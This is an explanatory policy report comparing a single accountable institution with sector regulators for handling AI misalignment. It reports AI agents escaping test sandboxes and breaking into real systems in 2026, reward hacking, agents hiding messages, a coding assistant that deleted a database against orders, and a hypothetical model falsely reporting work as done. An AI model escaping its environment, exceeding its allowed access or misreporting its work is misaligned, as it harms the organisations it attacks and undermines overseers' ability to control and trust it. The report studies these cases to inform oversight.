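# One accountable institution or many sector regulators for AI misalignment

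## What it means for a government to be responsible for misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Researchers have studied misalignment for years as a technical problem. In 2026, after AI agents from several companies got out of their test environments, it also became a question of which public body has to deal with it, and with what powers.

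Most governments already have sector regulators, agencies that each oversee one field, such as medical devices, banking or aviation. Under sectoral handling, each one deals with the AI failures that appear in its own field. The alternative is an accountable owner, one named institution that has the duty, powers and budget to deal with the risk and must answer for failure. The United States has not settled which approach to take. Gold reported for CNN in August 2026, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the White House had little agreement on who was ultimately responsible for AI oversight within the executive branch. The National Cyber Director's office, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon each had a share, and officials defended dividing the work this way as right for a technology that touches so many industries.

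### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

A small experiment shows a simple form of misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 30 writers, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It was able to move about and collect things, but it had learnt a different goal from the one its makers intended.

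Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write messages to trick pensioners out of their savings. The system does what its user wants. The difference between misuse and misalignment matters greatly for the design of institutions, because police and courts know how to pursue a person who intended harm, and there is no such person behind the coin agent.

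Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The much stricter definition of Bengio and colleagues requires that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, tested the European definition and an earlier version of the stricter one on a real case, in which a coding assistant wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident met the European definition but not the stricter one, because people regained control easily. An institution whose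 mandate used the broader definition would therefore have cases to work on now, while one using the stricter definition would be preparing for an event that has not yet happened.

Misalignment and loss of control overlap but are not the same. Most misaligned behaviour, like the coin example, comes nowhere near a loss of control. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment. Stix and colleagues allow for malfunctions that involve no unintended aim, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes accidental cases in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. A person might also order a system to undermine human control, in which case the cause would be misuse. So a body responsible for misalignment would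 not automatically be responsible for every loss of control, and the law creating it would have to define the limits of its responsibility.

### Why misalignment belongs to no industry

A few companies, the frontier developers, make the most capable general-purpose models. A developer trains a model, and hospitals, banks, airlines and software firms then use that same model, often with some adaptation. Misalignment arises during training. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours a model will acquire, and training can go wrong in at least two ways. The model may draw a wrong general lesson from its training data, as the coin agent did. Or the developer may train it towards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct,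 but no better at answering correctly.

Suppose a widely used model had that second fault. In a hospital it might produce a reassuring but wrong summary of a patient's record, in a bank a persuasive but unsound credit file, and in an airline workshop a maintenance log that looks complete but isn't. Three regulators would each see one odd incident, and nothing in their own field would connect it to the others. By contrast, a faulty brake is part of a car, so the road safety agency can trace it back to the factory.

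The sectors still matter a good deal, because the harm a misaligned system can do depends on where people deploy it. According to Bengio and colleagues, it depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what its operators allow it to do. A system that can open accounts, move money or rent computing power has many more ways to cause harm than a customer service chatbot. Sector regulators know these settings. They may also be the first to hear of trouble, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, so the developer's own checks can miss a fault. It is hard to decide who should be responsible because the cause lies with a few companies, while much of the evidence and most of the damage are in the sectors, and neither side can settle the question by definition.

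### The six jobs

"Responsibility" is too loose a word to compare institutions with. Gruetzemacher divides the handling of a loss-of-control incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, steps that closely follow the standard American guide to computer security incidents. That covers the period once something has gone wrong. A government also has to make rules beforehand and account for itself at the end, which gives six jobs:

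1. Noticing failures, through tests before release, reports from companies, or incidents in use.
2. Assessing them: whether the cause was misalignment, misuse or an ordinary fault, how serious it is, and who else relies on the same model.
3. Setting rules for the companies that train models and for the organisations that deploy them.
4. Restricting a model, by delaying its release, limiting its uses or forcing its withdrawal.
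5. Responding to an emergency, by containing a system that people can no longer direct and repairing the damage.
6. Answering to the public afterwards for what happened and for what the government did or failed to do.

One agency can do several of these jobs. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) compares AI testing to the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the results, publishes them and sets national standards. But a government can also do one job well and be unable to do another. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors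 for thousands of mills.

A government needs legal power to restrict a model, and the body that has a usable power may not be the one people expect. Gold recounts that when the US government wanted two Anthropic models off the market in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls because no law on AI oversight gave anyone a better tool. Legal powers can fall even further short in an emergency. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis.

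The fifth job also starts before a failure occurs. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the trading halts on stock exchanges, which somebody must design and install in advance. For a system that actively resists control, he recommends planned steps of increasing severity, up to shutting down networks or power supplies, which require authority at the level of national security. In either case, the response must first contain the system and then remove the threat, because lifting the containment too soon would restore the original danger. Such measures reach into telecommunications and energy, so even a single owner could not carry them out alone.

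The sixth job is probably the hardest to share. Several agencies can each run some of the tests, but if each can say after a disaster that another agency was responsible for the decisive part, the legislature has nobody to question.

### The range of arrangements

In the loosest arrangement, sector regulators do everything, each within its own field and using its existing powers. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this. It asks Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

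A government can centralise one step further by adding a coordinating body, a central office that brings agencies together but usually cannot regulate companies itself. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 is a recent example ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads it, alongside officials including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and that it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff.

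A central expert hub goes further because it has its own technical staff. It tests models and can share its knowledge with sector regulators, who keep the power to act. Britain's AI Security Institute, with over a hundred technical experts, is the best-known body of roughly this type. In July 2026 a new prime minister scrapped the technology department (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026), and the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would pass to the prime minister's office. The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence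 (CAISSI; Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). It has roughly 30 staff and tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies.

A lead office inside a department can have real power over companies, though it still answers to the head of that department. New York chose this form in its RAISE Act, which put an Office of AI Transparency inside the state's Department of Financial Services to regulate large developers of frontier models (PJ Media, *Trump's National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The tightest arrangement is an independent agency with its own statute, budget and leadership, partly insulated from the government of the day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactors, is an example.

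The arrangements are ordered by how much they concentrate responsibility, not by how strong they are. A well-staffed hub may find more faults than an underfunded independent agency. A country can also combine the forms, with a hub that assesses models, sector regulators that write most of the rules, and one department that has the power to restrict models.

### An early statement of the choice

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) set out much of this range when few governments had acted. The Project, an American think tank, believed that government should regulate AI sector by sector and according to its outcomes, and it asked where to put a new authority that would either regulate directly or support the existing agencies. It considered three places:

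| Location | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| New standalone agency | Gathers expertise and institutional memory; the task does not get lost among older duties | Highest set-up cost; draws work away from agencies that know their fields |
| New office in an existing department or agency | Cheaper and quicker; can use the host's legal powers | The host may bend the office to its older purposes; other agencies may not see it as neutral |
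| New unit in the Executive Office of the President | Neutral ground among the agencies | Cannot regulate directly; cannot bind independent agencies |

The Project worried about regulatory capture and mission drift, two terms that recur throughout the debate. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of some other narrow group, instead of the public. The Project thought this could happen if the new authority depended on fees from the companies, or if its staff expected to leave for jobs there. Mission drift happens when an agency's work moves away from the purpose it was set up for, and pressure from a host department can start it.

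The memo came out in June 2023, before the United States had a centre for testing advanced AI, and it covered "high consequence" uses of AI tools. Even the standalone agency would have sent each tool to a sector regulator for full review. That is sensible for software that reads X-rays, but it is not obvious which regulator would review a model that misbehaves in its developer's laboratory, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

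### One regulator, one owner, one contact point

Much of the argument is confused because people use "a single AI body" to mean three different things. A single regulator for all AI would cover hiring software, medical imaging, deepfakes, children's privacy and every other use of the technology. A single body responsible for misalignment would handle only models whose aims have gone wrong, so it would deal mostly with frontier developers and leave hiring software to the employment authorities. A single contact point would only give companies one place to call and to send models for testing.

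A strong objection to a single regulator for all AI is that one agency could never master medicine, banking and aviation at once. The objection is much weaker against a single agency responsible for misalignment, because its staff would mainly need to understand how training works. Being the government's point of contact does not make an agency responsible in this sense. Gold found that much of the industry wants CAISI to be the natural point of contact, especially for testing and standards. But in May 2026 the White House had CAISI delete its own announcement of new testing agreements and then kept it out of meetings between agencies. An agency in that position can still take questions from companies, but nobody could fairly hold it responsible for the outcome.

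The White House framework rejects a new body that makes rules for AI, but it rules out less than it seems to. It calls for Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand frontier models' capabilities and plan for the dangers, which covers much of the first two jobs. It does not name an institution that would answer for all six. Bills before Congress would change who does which jobs. One of them, described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), would put CAISI into law.

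The case for sectoral regulation is that AI causes harm in particular settings, and the agencies that already know those settings and have legal powers there can judge and correct the harm better than a new regulator could. On this view, a new regulator would duplicate the agencies' work and slow down useful technology, while a central office can handle the issues they share.

The case for making one institution accountable is that misalignment begins in the model, before sector regulators have a product to examine, so they encounter its effects separately and often late. Unless one institution must address misalignment in the model itself, there will be a coverage gap, a part of the risk that no agency has both the duty and the power to address.

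## How existing regulators would deal with misalignment in their own fields

Sectoral regulation works in four steps. An AI system fails in use, the regulator for that field receives a report, the regulator uses a power it already has, and the developer or the user changes the system. All four happened in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT. The authority had no AI law to apply, so it used its general power to make companies justify their use of personal data. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) describes how it barred the chatbot from the Italian market and gave OpenAI, the developer, a list of requirements. In late April OpenAI said it had dealt with the authority's concerns, and the service returned.

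The Italian complaint about ChatGPT concerned privacy, so nobody had to work out what the model had learned in training. This is much of the appeal of leaving misalignment to sector regulators. Many regulators' powers depend on outcomes, such as whether a patient was harmed or whether a car stops when it should. A regulator can order a correction without first establishing whether the cause was misalignment, an ordinary software bug or a careless user, which even the developer may not know.

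### Powers over medical devices, banks and cars

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosis or treatment. When a hospital learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death, it has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. Manufacturers have thirty days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows it to order an immediate stop to distribution. It can then order a recall after giving the manufacturer the chance of a hearing. The FDA rarely uses these powers, because companies usually recall faulty products themselves. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get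 advance approval for planned changes to a device, which suits frequently updated software.

The difficulty is the definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of hospital software from the definition, including programs for administration and patient records. It also removed some tools that advise doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasoning behind the advice. So a product that uses a general-purpose model to read scans is a device, but one that uses the same model to file letters and book appointments is not.

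Bank examiners regularly visit banks and read their files, so supervisors do not have to wait for someone to report an accident. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, supervisors can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, fine it, and in serious cases remove the executives responsible. The phrase is decades older than today's AI, but it can cover an unreliable AI tool as well as a badly kept ledger. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets supervisors examine bookkeeping and similar clerical work that a bank outsources, as if the bank had done the work itself.

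Britain puts more weight on personal responsibility. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the standards of conduct for senior managers in finance. They must act with integrity, share relevant information with the regulators and pay due regard to customers' interests, and a manager who falls short risks public censure, a fine or suspension from the role. Davies and Smakman think similar rules might change behaviour at AI developers. British law also lets the Treasury designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, and the financial regulators can then make rules for that supplier directly.

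American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and nobody approves a new model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acts afterwards. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge, and if it refuses, the agency can order a recall. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into Waymo after its driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, used the cameras on its buses to count about twenty cases, some after Waymo had updated the software. In December Waymo filed a formal recall, which consisted of another software update.

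Waymo writes its own driving software, so the company responsible for the recall could also correct the fault. A frontier developer is usually one or two steps removed from the device manufacturer, bank or carmaker that carries the legal duty. MacCarthy notes that American agencies typically do not regulate providers of general-purpose AI, and at most influence makers of specialised tools through their customers. New York City, for example, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool, even one they bought, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that some critics would put the liability on the vendor instead, because the vendor is better placed to fix the tool.

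### The same fault in a hospital, a bank and a power grid

Suppose a frontier developer's model has learnt to report tasks as finished when they are not. The developer wanted finished work, but training rewarded convincing reports of it, as in the experiment on persuasive answers described earlier. An American hospital, bank and grid operator use the model as an agent for routine work. The hospital has it contact patients whose test results need follow-up, and it marks some as contacted without sending them a message. The bank has it review alerts about suspicious payments, and it closes some without looking at them. The grid operator has it check the settings of protective relays, the devices that cut off a faulty line before the trouble spreads, and it logs some checks that it never made.

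| | Hospital | Bank | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator would see | A late diagnosis or a patient's complaint that looks like an office error; probably nothing at the FDA, because the software only does administration | Closed alerts with no review behind them, if examiners sample the right files | Missing checks at an audit, or a relay that fails when a line goes down |
| What it could order | A plan of correction; in the last resort Medicare, the public insurer for older people, can stop paying the hospital | An end to the use of the tool, a fresh review of the closed alerts, fines | A plan to put the lapse right; fines that can exceed a million dollars a day |
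| Whether it could reach the developer | No, unless the software counted as a device and the developer as its manufacturer | Possibly, by examining the developer as a company that does clerical work for the bank | No, because the law binds users, owners and operators of the grid |

All three regulators could stop the harm in their own fields. The hospital would go back to having staff telephone patients, the bank would review its alerts again, and the grid operator would send engineers to the relays. The bank supervisor is in the best position because its examiners can examine more than the log and it can warn every other bank at once.

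This fault is hard to notice, though, because the model gets the log wrong and the log is the first thing an inspector reads. Detecting it takes evidence from outside the system, such as the Austin school district had from its bus cameras. In the hospital, that evidence might come from a patient who rings to ask about a result. A patient who assumes that silence is good news won't ring, and the failure may stay hidden until the illness is advanced.

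The developer would hear about the fault from its customers. A bank under a supervisor's order has good reason to demand a repaired model, and a developer that wants to keep selling to banks has reason to supply one. A single hospital has far less bargaining power. The developer also might not repair the model itself. It could satisfy the bank by adding a second check to the bank's version, which would leave the underlying fault in every other copy.

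Britain may soon give its regulators wider powers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026, covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. According to *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*, a summary by the trade body ADS, the bill would let twelve sector regulators designate and regulate "critical suppliers". A frontier developer whose model ran inside the grid might qualify. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the government was also considering how the bill could cover loss-of-control risks, and how organisations could identify and report near misses. The unchecked relay would count as a near miss until a line failed.

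A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing a repeat, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Much of the power's scope will depend on the secondary legislation. On Smith's reading, Britain would gain a power over developers that applies wherever their models are used, which sector regulators have never had.

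### The reasons for relying on existing regulators

American administrations of both parties have preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. MacCarthy traces this approach to the Obama administration, which advised against broad regulation of AI research or practice and wanted officials to check first whether existing rules covered a new risk. The first Trump administration left AI to individual agencies and told them not to over-regulate. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to keep this approach and to create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

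Britain took a similar position in a March 2023 white paper. Under it, the Information Commissioner's Office deals with AI and privacy, the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in finance, and all regulators work from common principles such as fairness and accountability (Kaleka, *The AI Gambit*, 2024). The principles have no statutory force, so regulators have no legal obligation to enforce them. In March 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) described the country as still in "testing mode" on AI regulation. The King's Speech that May, which set out the government's bills for the session, contained no separate AI bill.

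The best-known argument for the British approach is that sector regulators know their own fields. Kate Jones heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the British regulators that do most of the work on AI. *AI requires multiple regulators with right resources, UK forum chief says* (Hersey, 2024) reports her view that AI is too widespread in society for any single regulator to oversee. Guha and colleagues make the same point about the United States, where at least eight agencies already have some authority over AI. A "superregulator" would lack these agencies' deep knowledge of employment, finance or medical devices.

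This argument is convincing about the uses of AI but less so about misalignment, because bank examiners and hospital inspectors are not experts on training models. Kaleka says the British system struggles most with general-purpose models, because one model can fall under several regulators at once, leaving it unclear who is responsible.

Existing regulators already have powers they can use. Congress might take years to create a new agency, which would then need staff, rules and its first court cases. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told companies that AI was not exempt from existing laws, and in 2026 the commission opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic under its ordinary consumer-protection powers.

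Outcome-based rules also avoid the need for a capability threshold. Guha and colleagues point out that a rule for models above a certain capability has to define that threshold precisely, and somebody must then decide whether each update triggers the legal duties again. The bank supervisor in the example doesn't have to do either, because an alert that nobody reviewed is a breach whichever version of the model closed it.

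A regulator that relies on outcomes usually learns from harm that has already happened. This is tolerable, and even efficient, when failures are frequent and mostly small, since the regulator can use each one to improve the next rule. It would be a poor way to deal with a loss of control, where the first serious case might be irreversible. I think most people who favor leaving misalignment to sector regulators have the frequent, small failures in mind.

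Guha and colleagues advise policymakers to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI or points to a gap in some other law. In response to the fear that chatbots will help people make biological weapons, they suggest that governments might do better to inspect the laboratories that synthesise genetic material outside the industry's screening consortium. The test is sensible, and for misuse it often leads back to an existing regulator. For misalignment, the answer is mixed. Hospitals already know how to handle a missed follow-up call, but a model that has learnt to report calls it never made is a problem specific to AI.

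The last argument is about staff and bureaucracy. Governments are short of AI experts, and Guha and colleagues worry that a new agency would recruit them from the agencies that already have a few. Congress would also face the difficult task of dividing up powers without duplication. But the shortage affects existing regulators too. According to Guha and colleagues, in 2024 the Justice Department listed one attorney for its programme on civil rights and AI and had asked for 24 full-time staff. Jones emphasised that the government should make sure regulators have the resources and skills. If a dozen regulators each need a team that understands frontier models, they may need more experts in total than a single centre would.

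The White House framework is weaker support for sectoral handling of misalignment than its wording suggests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress and gives agencies no instructions. It does not explain how existing regulators should handle misalignment, and risks from frontier models are not a major focus. The framework would also stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state borders and affects national security. CSET suspects that the administration would then prefer the federal government not to regulate it either. In that case, sector regulators would oversee the hospitals and banks that use a model, but no regulator, state or federal, would have rules for how the developer trains it.

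### Lessons from medicines and finance

Davies and Smakman drew lessons for AI from case studies of British rules on medicines, finance and carbon emissions, along with 28 interviews and three round tables. Some of the history supports using specialist regulators. Before the financial crash of 2007–8, Britain had one main financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, which critics thought had too broad a remit and relied on box-ticking. After the crash, the government abolished it and divided its work among more specialised bodies.

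Reporting is a weak point even in a mature field. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets doctors and patients report harmful reactions to medicines, but Davies and Smakman cite an estimate that about 90% of reactions go unreported. A study of cancer medicines approved in Europe found that companies had failed to complete 47% of the required follow-up studies on time. A patient with a bad reaction at least knows that something is wrong, but the people affected by a false completion report often would not, so that kind of fault could well be reported even less often.

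Davies and Smakman conclude that duties to promote growth can compromise regulators' safety work without much public benefit. Since 2021 the British medicines regulator has had to consider whether the country is attractive to the industry, and since 2023 the main financial regulators have had a secondary objective of international competitiveness. Davies and Smakman interviewed experts, some of whom believed that the medicines regulator had come to pay more attention to industry's needs than to patient safety. They add that two-thirds of medicines approved by faster routes generally did no better than existing treatments, and that medicines approved this way had more safety problems and withdrawals.

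The evidence for this is only suggestive. The claim about the regulator's priorities rests on interviews, and the figures on faster approval measure a particular procedure, which regulators used long before 2021. Financial regulation also offers a partial remedy, because the law ranks safety and stability above competitiveness. Still, the finding matters for AI because governments are moving in the same direction. Lewis Silkin reports that the Regulating for Growth Bill in the 2026 King's Speech would create sandboxes across the economy, and *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (Bacudo, 2026) adds that departments could revise or repeal rules they considered outdated or burdensome. The White House put its recommendation on existing regulators in a chapter about innovation and American dominance in AI. A hospital regulator under pressure to speed up the use of AI would find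 it harder to tell hospitals to switch off a popular model.

Davies and Smakman want Britain to keep its sector regulators and give them more money and firmer legal powers, alongside independent statutory institutions. They reject the advice to wait for better evidence before regulating, because regulators often need legal powers to collect that evidence.

### Which of the six jobs sector regulators do well

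Sector regulators are best at making rules for the organisations that use AI. They know what a hospital or a bank can reasonably check, and they can adjust the rules to the danger. A model that drafts newsletters needs less supervision than one that sets relays. They are also good at restricting a particular use. A supervisor can make a bank switch off a tool without taking it away from anyone else, which is less disruptive and easier to reverse than withdrawing the whole model.

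In an emergency, sector regulators can handle the local response, such as moving a hospital back to manual procedures. They cannot contain a model running in several sectors or on its developer's own computers. Narayan's October statement reflects this, as the government turned to the National Cyber Security Centre, a central department and the AI Security Institute to plan for AI agents that cause serious harm.

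Regulators have a good record of noticing failures where inspectors look for themselves, as in banking, and a poor one where they depend on somebody choosing to report. Guha and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI incidents, partly mandatory and partly voluntary, modelled on those that American agencies already run for medicines, aviation and workplace accidents. They argue that it would need little new capacity and would show regulators patterns across many incidents. Such a system would work best if reports from hospitals and banks were collected in one place, which would already depart from having each regulator handle its own field.

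Public accountability is fairly clear inside a field. If a bank fails, Parliament or Congress knows which officials to question. But nobody in the example would have to answer for the model, because no sector regulator had a duty to examine it.

The arrangement is weakest at assessing the cause. Someone would have to bring together the three reports in the example and get enough access to the model to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skill to do the testing, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, legal powers to access models, and any power to restrict or halt their deployment. The government had already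 conceded part of the point in September, when a spokesperson told Business Quarter that the existing framework might not always be enough as AI becomes more capable (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

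## What falls between sector regulators

Sector regulators deal with AI failures in their own fields, but a misaligned model can do harm that none of them addresses. It can go wrong while its developer is still training or testing it. Its faults can be spread so thinly across fields that nobody notices a pattern. It can damage an organisation that no sector regulator oversees. Even when a regulator notices a problem, its powers may extend only to the hospital or bank that uses the model. A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how much these gaps matter.

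### The agent escapes of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not know which model the agent ran on. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own.

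OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which it never meant to release, could find and exploit security weaknesses. To measure the most the models could do, it had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied on a sealed-off test environment instead. The models found a way out to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. A model that reports hospital calls it never made has a similar fault.

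Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and several hundred rows of a company's data.

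In August, Meta confirmed a similar case after a news site reported it. Irregular had again allowed internet access by mistake, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI both revealed further escapes on the same day that month (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

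OpenAI calls its models' behaviour misaligned, but Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models did what the test asked while mistaken about where they were. That description fits much of what happened, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7 badly. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real, and it continued. Anthropic also concedes that another model, Mythos 5, went further than the company wants its models to go.

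So each company classified its own incident. Both voluntarily brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. No American agency was required to check either classification, although it could determine whether a body responsible for misalignment had a case.

### Failures before any sector is involved

All the incidents at the three companies happened in internal tests. The American medical regulator can act only when a medical device is involved, a bank supervisor only when a bank is, and the road safety agency only when a vehicle is, and OpenAI's prototype was never going to be part of any of these.

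According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, on 8 May an agent in training received a task it could not complete offline and tried to get round the block on internet access. By 26 May other agents had got past the block, and around then an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a security test and allowed the test to continue. In early July the agents overloaded a shared software service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

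OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. A regulator might have interpreted the June alarm the same way OpenAI's staff did. But it would have had no test to finish, and it could have asked why agents that had reached the internet in May were still running in a similar environment in July.

Regulators also have a reason to step in during training that does not apply to most products, because a model can learn unwanted behavior before it is finished. In May the agents began leaving messages for one another on the shared service, which nobody had intended. OpenAI trained the prototype during those weeks. In July, after OpenAI had restricted the service, the prototype's agents found a new way to leave messages there. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model had learned the behavior in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier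 signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A regulator that waits for the finished product would find such behavior only after it had become part of the model.

The main objection to regulating this stage is that tests exist to bring out bad behaviour. If developers had to report every instance of cheating, they would send the regulator more reports than it could handle, and they might also test less. Congress has heard this argument, and one bill introduced in July would exempt events in structured testing from its reporting duty, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But the exemption could cover the incident that the sponsors cited in support of the bill. A narrower rule would require a report only when a test has effects outside the test environment. It would have covered the unauthorised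 internet access in May, but not ordinary cheating inside the environment.

### One flaw scattered over many fields

A single cause can also lead to incidents in several sectors, with each regulator seeing only those in its own. The 2026 incidents are an example, though across companies rather than sectors. Anthropic and Meta used the same outside tester, and both had a model reach the internet through a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company did not discover it until late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

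Once a model is in general use, its faults could scatter much more widely. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

### Illustration: ten sectors, counted separately and together

Ten sectors use the same model. If the model has a real flaw, each sector's regulator receives an average of 0.5 reports about it a year. If there is no flaw, each regulator still receives an average of 0.1 reports a year from noise, such as mistaken complaints. The reports arrive independently, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the average.

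Each regulator investigates once it has three reports. If the flaw is real, the chance that a particular regulator gets that many is 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125), or about 1.4%. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.9856^10, or about 13.5%. Suppose instead that one office counts all the reports and investigates at six. It would receive five reports on average if the flaw is real and one if there is only noise.

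| | Investigates a real flaw | Investigates harmless noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten regulators, each acting at three reports | 13.5% | 0.15% |
| One pooled count, acting at six reports | 38% | 0.06% |

Using the pooled count, a single office catches nearly three times as many real flaws as separate regulators do, with fewer than half as many false alarms. If only one suspicious pattern in a hundred comes from a real flaw, about 87% of the pooled office's investigations would find one, compared with slightly under half of the separate regulators'.

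The result does not depend on the thresholds of three and six. If the separate regulators acted at two reports, their success rate would rise to 61%, but their false alarm rate would rise to 4.6%. Acting on a pooled count of four would still do better on both measures, with a success rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 1.9%.

The result depends on the flaw being spread evenly. If all five expected reports came from hospitals, the health regulator would reach its own threshold of three about 88% of the time, while a central office with a threshold of six would reach it only 38% of the time. A central count should therefore add to the regulators' own thresholds, not replace them. A central count also depends on people filing reports. If nine in ten failures went unreported, as one estimate suggests for reactions to medicines in Britain, the central office would expect an average of half a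 report a year and would almost never reach six.

Defenders of sectoral regulation can reply that the gain comes from counting the reports together, which requires only a shared register. Any existing agency could run the register, every regulator could read it, and nobody would have to create an institution responsible for misalignment. They are right about the counting. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection even without a register. They compared the stolen login details that each had found and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

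A register would not settle what happens when the sixth report arrives. Someone has to decide whether a late diagnosis, a closed bank alert and a missing relay check should be counted as the same kind of problem, then get access to the model and find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI's alarm in June reached people whose job was to respond, and the test went on. If ten agencies could read an alarm on a register and none had to act on it, each could even more easily leave it to another. The regulators could agree that one of them must investigate, and that might be enough, but that agency would then be responsible for at least that part of the problem.

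### Harm to a bystander

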